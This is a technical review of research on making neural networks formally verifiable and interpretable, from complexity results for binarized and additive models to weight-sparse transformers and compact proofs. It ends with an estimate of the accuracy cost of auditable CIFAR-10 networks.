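A ReLU network is hard to explain because it can imitate any logic circuit. On inputs of 0 and 1, for example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "x1 and x2", as does a step neuron with a threshold of 2. A logic gate network is already a logic circuit. Circuits can also imitate ReLU networks on binary inputs without becoming unmanageably large. All four results in the last column of the table therefore also apply to threshold, binarized and logic gate networks. Barceló and colleagues proved that counting stays #P-complete for ReLU networks with hidden layers even when all the weights are small whole numbers.

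*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examines binarized networks directly, using nine tasks. Three involve finding explanations, including a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped and the closest inputs with the opposite answer. The other six concern the model as a whole, and include counting the inputs in a class and checking whether a feature never matters or only pushes the answer in one direction. All nine are tractable for decision trees, but none is tractable for threshold or binarized networks unless P = NP. One of the nine is finding a "minimum-cardinality explanation", an input with as few 1s as possible. This differs from a smallest sufficient reason, which is hard to find even for decision trees.

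A fast program for finding sufficient reasons would also solve every SAT problem quickly. Roughly, this is because any logic formula can be turned into a network that outputs 1 only when the formula is true and an extra input is 0. The program is then used to find a sufficient reason why the network outputs 0 when the extra input is 1. If the formula has no solution, the network always outputs 0, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. If it has a solution, the reason must contain at least one feature. The argument works even if all weights must be −1 or +1, because the network receives each input twice, and opposite weights on the two copies cancel wherever a neuron should ignore that input.

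In practice, binary activations may still save time. To find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features, a program can start with all the features and try removing them one by one, leaving each out if a verifier confirms that the output still can't change. A digit image with 784 pixels needs 784 verifier calls. For small networks on MNIST, Jia and Rinard reported average verification times of 0.015 seconds for a binarized network and 7.1 seconds for a ReLU network, so 784 calls would take about 12 seconds and an hour and a half, respectively. Those times are for limited changes to each pixel, but a full sufficient reason lets every omitted pixel take any value, which could take much longer to verify.

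### Compiling the network into a diagram

Another approach is to convert the whole network into a decision diagram. The conversion is hard but happens only once, and many later questions then take time proportional to the diagram's size. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) does this for networks with binary inputs, step neurons and real-valued weights. It converts each neuron into a diagram, then combines the diagrams according to the network's wiring. The result is a sentential decision diagram, a more general kind that can be exponentially smaller than an ordinary one.

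The networks classify black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels as one of two handwritten digits. Each network has a 7 × 7 grid of neurons, each of which takes nine pixels as input, followed by a 3 × 3 grid of neurons and one output neuron. Shi and colleagues trained the networks with sigmoid neurons, then replaced these with step neurons.

| Task | Test accuracy | Nodes in the diagram | Average flips to change the answer, all images | Average flips, test images |
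|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | not reported | not reported |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 11.77 | 4.47 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 3.62 | 2.61 |

The averages over all 2<sup>256</sup> possible images are exact. Most of those images look like noise, so the averages for test images are more relevant to practical use, but the first network is more robust by both measures. The two networks differ in accuracy by only 1.25 points, and the less robust one has the smaller diagram.

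For one image of a 0, the smallest sufficient reason was three white pixels. With those three fixed, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues set the other pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0.

These diagrams are small partly because the networks are small, and probably also because most neurons take only a few inputs. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' method timed out on a binarized network with 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons. In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and even a single neuron with n inputs and real-valued weights can need about 2<sup>n/2</sup> nodes.

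Binarized weights remove this problem for single neurons. With 256 inputs, the diagram needs at most about 16,000 nodes. Shi and colleagues tested intermediate precision on single neurons that tell 0 from 1. Rounding the weights to one digit gave about 97.8% accuracy, and two digits gave 98.6%. The diagrams grew exponentially with each extra digit, and at five digits the program ran out of memory on all ten neurons. Coarse weights reduced accuracy only slightly on this easy task, but combining the neurons into one diagram can still take exponential time.

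### Shapley values

Many explanation tools give each feature a score for its contribution to the output. The most common score is the Shapley value, which is how much revealing a feature changes the expected output, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. Suppose all eight inputs of the example neuron are equally likely. It outputs 1 for four of them, so the expected output is 0.5 before any feature is known. At (1, 1, 0) the output is 1, which is 0.5 higher. The three features play equivalent roles, so each gets a third of that increase, or 1/6.

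The calculation would be easier without the step. For the sum x1 + x2 − x3, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. This gives 0.5 for each feature at (1, 1, 0), with no need to consider different orders. The step makes a feature's effect depend on how close the others have brought the sum to the threshold.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that this difference can be large for models that add up a separate function of each feature. If each feature has only a few possible values, exact Shapley values take polynomial time to compute when the output is the sum itself, but computing them is #P-complete when a further step turns the sum into a yes-or-no answer. A discrete output therefore makes exact explanations of these models harder to compute, although the problem becomes tractable again if the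 weights and function values are small whole numbers.

A compiled diagram also makes exact Shapley values quick to compute, provided the diagram is small enough to build and the features are statistically independent. Leopoldo Bertossi and Jorge León used this approach on a binarized network in 2023 and reported that it was far faster than treating the network as a black box.

In *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, Leblanc and Germain (2022) compute Shapley values without the diagram. Their networks have real-valued weights, and those with one hidden layer output a weighted sum of step neurons. The Shapley values for the whole network are therefore weighted sums of the values for each neuron. Computation time is exponential only in the largest number of inputs to any one neuron, which they limited to two in their experiments. The reduction in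 computation time comes from this limit and the single hidden layer.

### A network small enough to read

Leblanc and Germain's main aim was a network that people can understand without an explanation tool. Their training method adds one neuron at a time, and each new neuron fits the error that the previous ones left. For house prices in California, it produced a network with five hidden neurons. The predicted price, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, starts at 1.00, and each true condition adds a fixed amount:

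| Condition on the block of houses | Amount added |
|---|---|
| median income above 65.46 (thousand dollars) | 1.27 |
| median income + 0.59 × median house age above 63.56 | 1.01 |
| median income above 28.20 | 0.60 |
| more than 622 bedrooms in total | 0.36 |
| median house age above 20 years | 0.27 |

A block with a median income of $40,000, a median age of 30 years and 700 bedrooms meets the last three conditions, so the prediction is $223,000. Raising the income to $46,000 would also satisfy the second condition and add $101,000 to the prediction.

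Leblanc and Germain compared small networks of this kind with decision trees, using the mean squared error on test data:

| Tree depth | Tree error | Hidden neurons | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.641 | 5 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.578 | 7 | 0.585 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 8 | 0.502 |

The networks match the trees and grow more slowly, because each extra level can double the size of a tree. But a network with 158 hidden neurons, trained by the same method, had an error of only 0.32. In dollars, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about $57,000 for the large network and $80,000 for the five-neuron one. On this dataset, using the five-line formula therefore adds about $23,000 to the typical error.

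Leblanc and Germain compared their method only with others that use binary activations or binary weights, so its loss of accuracy relative to ordinary networks is unknown. When it was not limited to a handful of neurons, the method had the lowest error on three of seven datasets. On hourly bicycle rentals, its squared error was about twice that of the best alternative. On house prices, even the five-neuron network beat the best of the other methods, which had an error of 1.65 with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. This suggests that the other methods trained poorly on this kind of data.

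### Restricting how features combine

Four of the five conditions in the house-price network depend on a single feature, so it is nearly an additive model. An additive model applies a separate function to each feature and adds the results. A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each function. As a classifier, it resembles a single threshold neuron, except that a separate function transforms each input first.

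Bassan and colleagues found many questions easier to answer because of this structure. If a feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all to find how much that feature could change the sum. It can then rank the features by this effect and keep the strongest, as for a single neuron. The table compares neural additive models with ordinary neural networks. Unless marked otherwise, the questions concern classifiers.

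| Question | Ordinary network | Additive, few values per feature | Additive, many or continuous values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | NP-complete | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | coNP-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial time | a polynomial number of NP questions |
| Counting, Shapley values | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
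| Shapley values when the output is a number | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

With continuous values, most of the advantage disappears because finding the highest and lowest output of each small network is a hard verification problem. The smallest sufficient reason is still easier to compute, because a program can find it with a manageable number of verifier calls.

The activation function matters less than one might expect. If each feature's function is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, a program can calculate its highest and lowest points directly. The program can then answer the first three questions in polynomial time, even with continuous values. An additive model made of splines can therefore be easier to explain than one made of piecewise-linear networks.

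Additive models cannot represent interactions between features, such as a drug that is dangerous only for patients above a certain age. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) allows some functions to depend on several features at once. It proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if no function combines more than a fixed number of features.

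They also found two ways around this. One is to keep the interactions sparse. If the features fall into small groups that don't interact with each other, a program can treat each group as a single component, and the number of solver calls grows only in proportion to the model's size.

The other approach is to look for a stricter kind of explanation, one that must hold even if a shared feature takes a different value in each function. Suppose two functions share the feature x2, and the model answers "yes" when their sum is at least 0. They output −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the answer doesn't depend on x2. Under the stricter definition, however, both functions could output −2, making the sum −4, so the explanation has to include x2. Such an explanation is always valid but may be longer than necessary.

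Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets, letting the omitted features vary only within a radius of 0.1 around their actual values. They compared them with two versions of the method that drops features one at a time, using alpha-beta-CROWN for all proofs. With sparse interactions, the new method gave the shortest explanations on average on all nine datasets and was fastest on seven. On German Credit, its explanations contained 31% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 66% for the older methods. It took 216 seconds per explanation, compared with 1,620 and 3,064. On California house prices, its explanations were barely shorter and took five times as long.

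Models with sparse interactions lost at most 1.1 percentage points of accuracy compared with models that included every pair of features, and they were more accurate on three datasets. Both kinds of model are additive, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy either loses relative to an unrestricted network.

### Proved circuits in ordinary networks

Some exact explanations need no special architecture. Researchers who study how networks work internally often look for a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. To test a candidate, they replace the outputs of all the other parts with fixed values, such as zero, and check on sample inputs whether the final output stays nearly the same.

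*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaced the samples with a proof. The researchers placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gave both the same input, and used alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance for every small change to the input. Their program starts with the whole network and removes a part whenever the proof still succeeds without it. They tested it on standard image networks from the verification literature. In the table, a circuit holds if it stays within the tolerance for every permitted change.

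| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold | Proved circuits that hold | Mean size, sampled / proved | Mean time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| German traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

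The 100% figures follow from the method, which accepts only proved circuits. The more informative results are how often sampled circuits fail and how few extra parts the proved ones need. The method leaves the network unchanged, so it adds computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy. However, it works only on networks that a verifier can handle, which excludes most large ones.

A proved circuit isn't necessarily the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues give the example of three components that output x2, x1 and x1, which the network combines with XOR. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the result is x2. Removing both copies leaves the result unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so a program that tests one removal at a time would keep all three components. They proved that this can't happen if, for instance, adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Even then, a different,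 smaller circuit may exist.

### Whether an easily computed explanation is useful

Computational complexity measures a computer's work, not a person's understanding, and Barceló and colleagues do not present it as the definitive measure of interpretability. A model can be easy to read but hard to analyse. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a list of rules for recognizing a common hollyhock:

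1. If the foliage is deciduous and the leaves are heart-shaped, answer yes.
2. Otherwise, if the foliage is not deciduous, answer no.
3. Otherwise, if the flowers are large and the stem is light green, answer yes.
4. Otherwise, answer no.

Anyone can follow these rules, but all nine of Audemard and colleagues' questions are intractable for rule lists in general. Conversely, a program can quickly answer many questions about a 5,900-node diagram that nobody could understand by reading.

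Short, exact explanations can be unhelpful too. The three white pixels fully account for the answer "0", but they wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to know what makes the image a 0. A sufficient reason must hold for every way of filling in the other pixels, including images no one would write. For an engineer, the same three pixels are useful evidence that the network relies on a shortcut. Leblanc and Germain defend their house-price formula by pointing to its simple form, but they did not test whether people understand it better than a tree.

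The objection is weaker when someone already has a precise question. An auditor who asks whether an applicant's gender can ever change a loan decision needs a correct yes or no, and can use it without understanding the network. But the auditor may never get that answer if finding it takes too much computation.

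## What would checkable components cost a language model?

One restriction on a language model's weights multiplies the compute it needs by 100 to 1,000, and this is the best-measured penalty of any such restriction. Changing the activation functions has had a far smaller penalty. But engineers made most of those changes for speed, and no one appears to have verified a full-sized language model as a result.

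A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Its pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text. Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers apply ordinary neurons to each token separately. Both read from and add to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream.

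### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, each neuron has thousands of connections, which makes its role hard to trace. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI with very few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also zeroed three quarters of the activations at each point in the network. The neurons still use GELU and the attention layers still use softmax, so the networks are not piecewise linear. They are easier for a person to read, but a verifier would still have to enclose curved functions. Their loss in performance is therefore only an analogue of the loss from using discrete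 activations.

To measure a model's readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks about Python code, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. It gave every neuron and channel an on/off switch and froze whatever was off at its average value. It then trained the switches to keep both the error and the number of active parts low. The switches were step functions, so training them required a substitute slope, as in binarized networks. They measured readability as the number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

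Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

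Gao and colleagues found a fault in another circuit. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A sparse model that nobody would deploy therefore helped to find a weakness in ordinary ones.

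The evidence that the circuits show how the model works is weaker. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but found signs that the circuits do not reflect the full model's computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that freezing a part of the model at its average value is a weaker test than giving it values from unrelated text. The stricter test was much harder to pass in their early experiments.

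### The trade-off curve and the computing bill

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's pretraining loss against the size of its circuits. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, widening the model gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same number of connections can be spread over more neurons. A designer can recover lost performance by enlarging the model, as Lazarus and Kochenderfer did with their binarized game-playing networks.

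Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation than a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. At that rate, if a dense model cost $1 million to train, a comparable sparse model would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Much of the penalty comes from hardware. Graphics processors have special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units provide about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so a program must either multiply all the zeros in the fast units or pick out the nonzero weights in the slow ones. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not process scattered weights as fast as solid blocks, because connecting any weight to any arithmetic unit takes up space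 on the chip. Other parts of the penalty may be temporary. Many neurons stop contributing during training, for example, and better training methods might prevent this.

Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best dense ones. As of 2025, they had not managed to scale their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

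Gao and colleagues therefore see the sparse models mainly as research tools. One option is to train sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. Another is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. In a small test, the researchers changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. This approach requires training an extra model to study, but the deployed model loses no performance.

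### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a short rule describing when each weight matters across all of a model's usual text. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had another language model write candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule was that the weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

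To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed only if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else instead undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, and its average score had to reliably meet the standard on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
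|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. In the sparse model, a nonzero weight was about six times more likely to have a reliable rule, and there are far fewer nonzero weights to explain. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model had no reliable rule. Some may have roles that a rule about neighbouring tokens can't express, such as tracking whether the text is inside an open string. The percentages depend on the language model that writes the rules, although the ranking of the four models did not change. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

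### Replacing the activation function

Many recent language models use SwiGLU in their MLP layers. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by the other. Noam Shazeer introduced it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and compared it with alternatives in a model with about 220 million parameters that fills in missing text. All versions had the same number of parameters:

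| Activation function | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.679 |
| ReGLU (SwiGLU with ReLU in place of the smooth curve) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |

Replacing GELU with ReLU did not measurably worsen performance. Replacing SwiGLU with ReLU raised the loss by 0.041, which means the model gave the correct token about 4% less probability on average. ReGLU, which keeps SwiGLU's multiplication but not its smooth curve, had a loss only 0.009 higher than SwiGLU's, so most of the 0.041 comes from losing the multiplication. But ReGLU is not piecewise linear, because the product of two weighted sums is curved, so the useful change for a verifier is replacing SwiGLU with ReLU, despite the larger increase in loss.

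Results are similar for larger models. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and found that ReLU performed about as well as smooth functions (*ReLU Strikes Back*, 2023). They chose ReLU for speed, because it outputs exactly zero for most inputs and a program can skip the weights that those zeros would multiply.

Squared ReLU, which outputs the square of any positive sum, came from an automated search for transformers that need less compute to train (So and colleagues, 2021, *Primer*). It improved the models, and Nvidia later used it in Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters. Squared ReLU causes no performance loss, but it is curved for positive sums, so it lacks ReLU's main advantage for a verifier.

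None of these replacements makes the whole model piecewise linear, because they leave the attention layers unchanged, and those layers make even tiny transformers hard to verify. Using ReLU neurons in a language model reduces performance only slightly, but by itself it makes only part of the model easier to verify.

Anthropic has also tried an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret (Elhage et al., 2022, *Softmax Linear Units*). It multiplies each neuron's summed input by a softmax over the whole layer, which suppresses weakly active neurons. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a plausible explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance, although some features may have become harder to find. The function is probably harder for a verifier to handle than GELU, because softmax makes each neuron's output depend on all the others in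 its layer.

### Fewer bits and fewer values

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restricts weights to −1, 0 and 1 in a design called BitNet b1.58. With 700 million parameters, the restricted model had a perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 12.87, compared with 12.33 for an ordinary model of the same size. With 3 billion parameters, the restricted model did slightly better, at 9.91 against 10.04. The design was meant to improve efficiency, and the larger restricted model ran 2.7 times faster than its ordinary counterpart and used about a quarter of the memory.

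These are the weights of a binarized network, but the activations have eight bits, so a neuron's condition doesn't reduce to a count of true statements. Restricting the activations to two values as well reduces performance much more. *Binary and Ternary Natural Language Generation* (2023), by Zechun Liu and colleagues, describes a news summarization model restricted in this way. Its score for word overlap with human-written summaries was 35.6, about nine points below the unrestricted model's. Like the binarized ImageNet networks, such models usually keep some operations in ordinary arithmetic, which rules out the fast verifiers.

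Gao and colleagues tested whether their sparse circuits still work when each node can take only two values. They inserted a step function at every node, fitted its two output levels and measured the error on each task. Many circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but circuits from models with more total weights tended to tolerate the change better. So did circuits from models with more nonzero weights, even though those circuits are larger. The conditions that make a circuit small are therefore not the same as those that let it run on binary values.

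Some nodes needed more than two values. One needed three, to mark whether the text was outside a list, inside a list or inside a nested list. Others grew steadily through the text, which helped the model favour recent tokens. A person can easily understand these nodes, but a step function would destroy the information they carry. The experiment covered only circuits for narrow tasks, so it gives no estimate of how much performance a whole language model would lose with binary activations.

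Codebooks are a less severe way to make activations discrete. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaces a layer's activations with the sum of a few fixed vectors, chosen from a large list as the closest matches. The aim was to make the model easier to inspect. A researcher can look up when the model uses each vector, and can switch one on to steer the text towards a topic. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models to work this way and reported only a modest loss of performance. Checking every combination of vectors is still infeasible, because choosing 8 vectors from 10,000 gives about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> combinations for a single token at a single layer.

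### Compact proofs

Another approach leaves the components unchanged and uses an understanding of the trained network to shorten the proof. Jason Gross and colleagues developed it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), and Gross explained it in an AXRP podcast interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over a stated set of inputs. Its length is measured by the time needed to check it, not counting the time spent studying the network and finding the proof.

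The simplest way to prove something about a network is to run it on every input. Gross and colleagues studied tiny transformers that receive a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers, each from a list of 64, there are about 16.8 million inputs, and checking them all takes about a minute. Gross told AXRP that checking every input with 20 numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

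A shorter proof relies on how the transformer works. Its one attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight. A proof can check these two steps separately instead of trying every combination. One version groups the inputs by their last number, their largest number and the largest of the others. For four numbers, this reduces 16.8 million inputs to at most 262,144 groups. Within each group, the proof assumes the worst case for everything else.

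These assumptions make the guarantee weaker. Checking every input showed that the networks were about 99.9% accurate. The proof with three-value groups guaranteed about 95%, and one that took less computation guaranteed a little over 80%. The proofs don't change the networks, so performance does not fall. The drawbacks are the work of understanding the networks and the gap between their true and guaranteed accuracy.

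Gross argues that reasonably short proofs require understanding, so the length of a proof can measure how well someone understands a network. Using this measure would also make it harder for an automated tool to produce explanations that merely sound convincing.

The obstacles become more serious in larger models. Many small terms in a network roughly cancel on typical inputs, but a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress these terms, which would again restrict the networks and possibly reduce their performance. Non-linear functions also seem to be the hardest part to compress into a short proof. The first networks avoided most of this difficulty because they had attention but no MLP layer.

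Later work has added neurons, but the networks are still very small. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations (reorderings) of five objects. Checking their proofs took about a third as long as running every input, and the proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. In 2025 Gross described a plan to generate proofs almost automatically from crosscoders, additional networks trained to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features. Such a proof would still have to bound the error between the description and the model. No one appears to have published a compact proof about a model that writes ordinary text.

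### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

All the restrictions meant to aid inspection assume that ordinary networks are hard to read. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition.

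Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, looked at the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, and also argues that many apparently unrelated roles are connected. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence of letters.

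The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Other groups have tested related claims with more specific measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate a model's activations into readable parts.

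*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

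Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines how many neurons matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons were also 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where a neuron fires from random text. According to the paper, some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

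Sparsity looks less impressive when measured by the number of neurons needed instead of their share. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study published under a pseudonym, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction would therefore mean considering about 20 times as many neurons in the largest model. The study did not test whether each neuron has one main job, so it does not refute that claim.

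Readable neurons would not make the rest of the model readable. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) considers superposition unlikely in the neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream, which carries information between layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they did better than keyword searches.

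If Cammarata is right, a developer who only wants to inspect a language model may not need to restrict it at all, and the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty for sparse weights would be hard to justify for inspection alone. A proof would still require the developer to bound each neuron's effect for every permitted input, including the weak activations that a short description leaves out. Their effects can matter even if each is small, because hundreds of thousands of them might add up in the worst case.

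## Can the cost be measured, and is there always one?

Researchers can measure the performance cost, but only after choosing the task, the property to prove, the time allowed for the audit and the measure of performance. Published figures for CIFAR-10 range from zero to 37 percentage points, depending on those choices. On tabular data, where each column has its own meaning, the cost is often close to zero.

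### A definition

For a fixed task and property, let S(f) be the score of a network f, and let C(f) be the cost of auditing it. If the auditor can spend at most B, the auditability tax is:

tax(B) = max<sub>all f</sub> S(f) − max<sub>f with C(f) ≤ B</sub> S(f)

The performance cost is the gap between two scores. The first is the best score of any network the designer could train with the available data and effort, auditable or not. The second is the best score among networks that can be audited within the budget. For example, the score might be clean accuracy, and the audit might check that no pixel change of up to 2/255 alters the answer. The budget might limit the computing time a verifier needs to check this on a full test set.

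Three papers contain enough figures for a rough calculation on CIFAR-10. The binarized networks come from Jia and Rinard, and the ReLU networks they were compared with come from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018). Xiao's team also trained versions without the penalty that encourages each neuron to stay on or stay off. For the first term, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports 83.34% clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained ReLU network.

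| Budget for 10,000 images | Best timed network that fits | Clean accuracy | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | binarized, small layout | 46.58% | 36.8 |
| 30 minutes | binarized, large layout | 47.35% | 36.0 |
| 8 days | ReLU with the penalty, small layout | 61.12% | 22.2 |
| 11 days | ReLU without the penalty, small layout | 64.64% | 18.7 |
| no limit | ordinary ReLU | 83.34% | 0 |

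The performance cost falls in steps as the time budget for verification grows. An auditor with a day can do no better than one with half an hour, because none of the timed networks takes between half an hour and a day to verify. These figures are approximate because the ordinary network may have had a larger architecture than the others, the times come from different computers, and the verifier had a limit of 120 seconds per image, which left 4.7% of images unresolved for the network in the 11-day row. Current verifiers would probably check the ReLU networks in much less time.

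Under this definition the tax can't be negative, because the networks in the first term include every auditable network. The difference between two architectures can be negative, though. If a binarized network outperforms a ReLU network, either the designer should have used the binarized one anyway, or the ReLU network was not the best available.

### Two separate losses

Binarizing accounts for only part of the gap in the table. At 2/255, the binarized networks had lower clean accuracy than ReLU networks of the same layout, by 14.1 points for the large layout and 14.5 for the small one. But those ReLU networks had already lost accuracy because Xiao's team trained them to be robust and quick to verify.

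*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measures this second loss more cleanly because it trains a single ReLU architecture, CNN7, in several ways. Adversarial training trains the network on images that an attack has altered. Certified training computes a bound on the worst case and adjusts the weights to improve that bound, so that a verifier can later prove robustness. MTL-IBP, the certified method in the table, combines the two.

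| Training of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 | Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 91.27% | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| Certified | 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| Certified | 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, certified training lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points and adversarial training lowered it by 2.6, so the other 9.9 points were lost to making the robustness provable. At 8/255, the losses were 37 and 12.6 points, a difference of 24.4. If a buyer wants a robust network in any case, the adversarially trained network is the right baseline, and the loss is 9.9 or 24.4 points. If the buyer cares only about accuracy on unaltered images, the loss is the full 12.5 or 37 points.

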